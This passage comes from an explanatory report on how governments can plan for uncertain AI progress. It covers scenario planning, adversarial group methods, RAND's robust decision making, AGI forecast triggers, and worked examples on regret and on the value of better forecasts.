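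Planners can also work backwards from an organisation's objectives. They imagine results much better or worse than usual and ask what could cause them. A typical set of scenarios for the British economy might run from a 2% contraction to 5% growth, so planners would ask what could produce a 10% contraction. They would discard 3,000% growth because nobody could explain how it would happen. But experts disagree about which explanations are plausible for AI, so discarding outcomes this way might remove the future that planners most need to consider.

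### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

People in groups mostly discuss what several of them already know, so an objection that only one person has thought of may never come up. Goodwin and Wright recommend borrowing two methods from research on group decisions:

- **Devil's advocacy.** One subgroup makes a proposal and another attacks its assumptions and recommendations.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** Subgroups develop opposing proposals, then meet to debate the assumptions behind them.

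Suppose a ministry's plans assume that AI will advance slowly. A devil's advocate would look for faults in that assumption. In a dialectical inquiry, a second team would make the best case for rapid progress and draw up a plan for it, giving the ministry a worked-out alternative as well as a list of objections.

David Schweiger and colleagues compared both adversarial methods with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Participants thought the adversarial methods led to better recommendations and more questioning of assumptions. But they were rating their own groups' work, so the experiment doesn't show that the methods improved decisions.

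People who really disagree may be more useful than people who role-play disagreement. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent led people to search more widely for information on all sides of an issue than role-played dissent did. But groups usually dislike sincere dissenters, even those who have improved the group's thinking.

Delphi reduces that problem by keeping its members anonymous. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv suggested assigning roles to Delphi panellists, such as optimist or pessimist. Goodwin and Wright would add an agent provocateur, who submits a very different forecast and criticises the other members' reasons. That forecast could distort the result. If nine experts say 10% and the provocateur says 80%, the average rises to 17%, even if the provocateur doesn't believe 80%. The organiser should circulate the provocateur's reasons but leave the number out of the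 final average.

In scenario planning, once a subgroup has finished its story, at least one other subgroup should challenge it. If participants come from several organisations, Goodwin and Wright advise preserving their disagreements at least until the group discusses what to do. Denmark uses organised challenge during real crises. Its "Pandora Cell" brings together experts to work out how a crisis could get worse, then gives managers three to five specific problems to watch for, according to the National Academies.

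### Robust decision making

Four scenarios can cover only a few combinations of uncertainties, but a computer can examine millions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, used this ability to develop robust decision making at RAND. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, including when people with different values judge the results. These are the main steps:

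1. The people involved list their possible actions, the uncertainties they can't control, their measures of success, and the ways in which actions and uncertainties might affect the results.
2. A computer simulation works out how each strategy would perform in a large number of futures.
3. Analysts calculate each strategy's regret in each future, meaning how much worse it does than the best strategy for that future.
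4. They look for futures in which a promising strategy does badly, change the strategy, and test it again.
5. They add surprises that break with current trends, then describe the futures in which the strategy would still fail.

The last step tells decision-makers what they are betting on if they adopt the strategy.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed strategy was robust, but they eventually found a robust strategy that set environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusted policy annually to meet them, as long as the cost stayed within limits. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, call such a limit a "safety valve" because it lets emissions cuts go ahead without becoming too expensive. The strategy performed well under four different sets of values, but other RAND experts stood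 in for the people the policy would affect. The study was a demonstration and made no policy recommendations.

The table shows how regret works, using invented costs for three government policies on AI. Each figure includes spending and damage, in millions of dollars.

| Policy | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly | AI stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 200 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
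| Start a crash safety programme | 80 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Hire a small team and expand it if needed | 100 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

If AI advances fast, waiting costs $120 million more than the crash programme. Someone who planned for a single predicted future would never choose the small team, because it is never the cheapest policy. But it never costs more than $20 million above the cheapest.

Probabilities can still help the government choose. The small team has the lowest expected cost for anyone who puts the chance of fast progress between about 9% and 56%, however they divide the rest between slow progress and a stall. An expert who says 15% and one who says 50% can therefore both favor the small team. The government needs to settle their disagreement only if it has other reasons to care about the answer.

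Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that pursuing predictions can be "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change. His alternative is to search for a robust strategy, but this requires a model of how actions lead to results, and AI has no well-tested model of that kind. If the people who build the simulation overlook a way for AI to cause harm, running it many times will not reveal that harm. There may also be no robust strategy if the only options are to ban a technology or allow it.

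### RAND's advice on forecasts of AGI

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review of AGI forecasting, advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They compare this with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. They cite work by Richard Danzig, and by Matan Chorev and Joel Predd, arguing that national security officials routinely have to act while deeply unsure where technology is heading. Language models drafted most of the review, so readers should judge its advice by the reasons given more than by RAND's reputation.

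A labour ministry could use the spread of AGI forecasts to write one scenario for 2030 and another for 2050, then look for policies that help in both. Sarma and colleagues give the example of having technical staff who can evaluate AI systems. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. For example, a ministry that waits to see how AI affects jobs assumes it will have years to react. It should write that assumption down, so officials know to change the policy if it starts to look wrong.

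The right moment to act depends on the policy area. Sarma and colleagues think security policy should respond when an AI system first shows a dangerous capability, even if the developer has not released the system. Employment policy can respond to changes in wages and job losses, but governments have to build retraining programmes and pass legislation years in advance.

The review recommends explicit triggers for reassessing plans but warns against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. These positions are compatible if crossing a trigger requires officials to review their plans but leaves them free to decide what to do. The warning partly reflects experience, since policy did not change dramatically when AI systems passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years. Officials could ignore a duty to reassess just as easily, so it should have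 a deadline and a named person responsible.

A trigger also has to be measurable. One of the review's suggested triggers is AI being able to complete software projects that last several weeks, but METR's current tasks are too short to confirm this.

Sarma and colleagues would also like forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether her policy would change that chance. She would learn more from two forecasts, such as 20% if the government does nothing and 12% if it funds better security. However, the government will do only one of these, so nobody will be able to score the other forecast.

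### The probabilities behind a choice of scenarios

A planner who refuses to estimate probabilities still has to decide which scenarios to spend money on. If two disasters would cause equal damage and cost the same to prepare for, but she pays to prepare for only one, she is acting as if that one were more likely. Robust decision making doesn't avoid this problem, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to simulate, and the rest are in effect given a probability of zero.

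Governments usually make these judgements openly. Santamaria told the National Academies workshop that countries decide what to invest in partly by scoring how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. Goodwin and Wright discuss a proposal to prepare for a range of crises, including ones that nobody expects, but they find no systematic method for ranking the crises or showing that the preparation would be worth its cost. They also accept that a reliable probability, even a very low one, lets an organisation work out how much to spend.

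Vivid scenarios can be too persuasive when they are presented without probabilities. Suppose an official reads a scenario in which a criminal gang steals an AI model, attacks the grid during a January cold spell and leaves a city without power. The details make the scenario easier to imagine but less probable than a city losing power for any reason. Goodwin and Wright warn that a detailed scenario can make people too confident that it will happen.

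A vivid disaster can also distract officials from the downsides of preventing it. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued because of badly designed regulation. They add that concern about being unprepared, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of spending.

These are good reasons to state probabilities, but officials often need to know only whether a probability is above or below a certain level.

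### When a better forecast is worth buying

Suppose preparing for an AI disaster costs $10 million and would cut the loss from $200 million to $50 million. If the disaster has probability p, preparation saves an average of $150 million × p. It is worth the money when

150p > 10, or **p > 6.7%**

The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance of disaster | Don't prepare | Prepare |
|---|---|---|
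| 2% | $4 million | $11 million |
| 6.7% | $13.3 million | $13.3 million |
| 12% | $24 million | $16 million |
| 30% | $60 million | $25 million |

If one expert puts the risk at 12% and another at 30%, they disagree considerably, but both estimates support preparing. The government would gain nothing for this decision by paying to find out who is right. Estimates of 2% and 12% are closer together but support different decisions, so a better forecast could be valuable.

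To see how valuable, suppose the government thinks each of these two experts is equally likely to be right. The chance of disaster is then 7%, so it should prepare, at an expected cost of $13.5 million. If it could first learn for certain which expert was right, it would prepare only in the 12% case. Its expected cost would fall to (4 + 16)/2, or $10 million, so the information would be worth up to $3.5 million. A less reliable study would be worth less:

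| Chance that the study picks the right expert | Most the government should pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.5 million |
| 80% | $2 million |
| 60% | $0.5 million |
| 53% or less | Nothing |

If the panel identifies the right expert 53% of the time or less, the government should prepare whatever the study finds. Even at 60%, the study would be worth far more than a small panel's fees, but it is harder to know whether a panel can be right that often. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose view of long-term risk to trust. Better expert judgement is therefore worth buying when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the answer will come before the decision, and there is some evidence that the experts can tell the two cases apart.

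The government could also try to lower the break-even point. If it could prepare for $2 million instead of $10 million, preparation would be worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster was above 1.3%, and the experts who said 2% and 12% would agree on what to do. But if preparation still cost $10 million and cut the loss only to $125 million, the break-even point would rise to 13.3%, and the experts who said 12% and 30% would no longer agree. It may be more useful to ask experts how well the preparation would work than how likely the disaster is, particularly if the government can test their answers in a drill.

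The method helps less with extreme losses. Spending $10 million to prevent a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.001%, but nobody has a forecasting record that could show whether an expert can tell 0.001% from 0.0001%. Preparation is easier to justify if it also has everyday benefits, such as a testing team that finds ordinary software faults.

A government can sometimes save money by using a trigger, which means waiting for a warning sign before it prepares. Suppose that in the earlier example, where preparation costs $10 million, the chance of disaster is 5%, slightly too low to justify preparing now. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $10 million. Now suppose that a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing and would come before four out of five disasters. If the government prepares only when it sees the sign, its expected cost falls to $5 million,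 even though most warnings will be false alarms. If preparation takes so long that half of the disasters with a warning strike before it is finished, the expected cost rises to $8 million. To use this approach, the government would have to ask its experts which signs are likely to come first and how much time they would leave.
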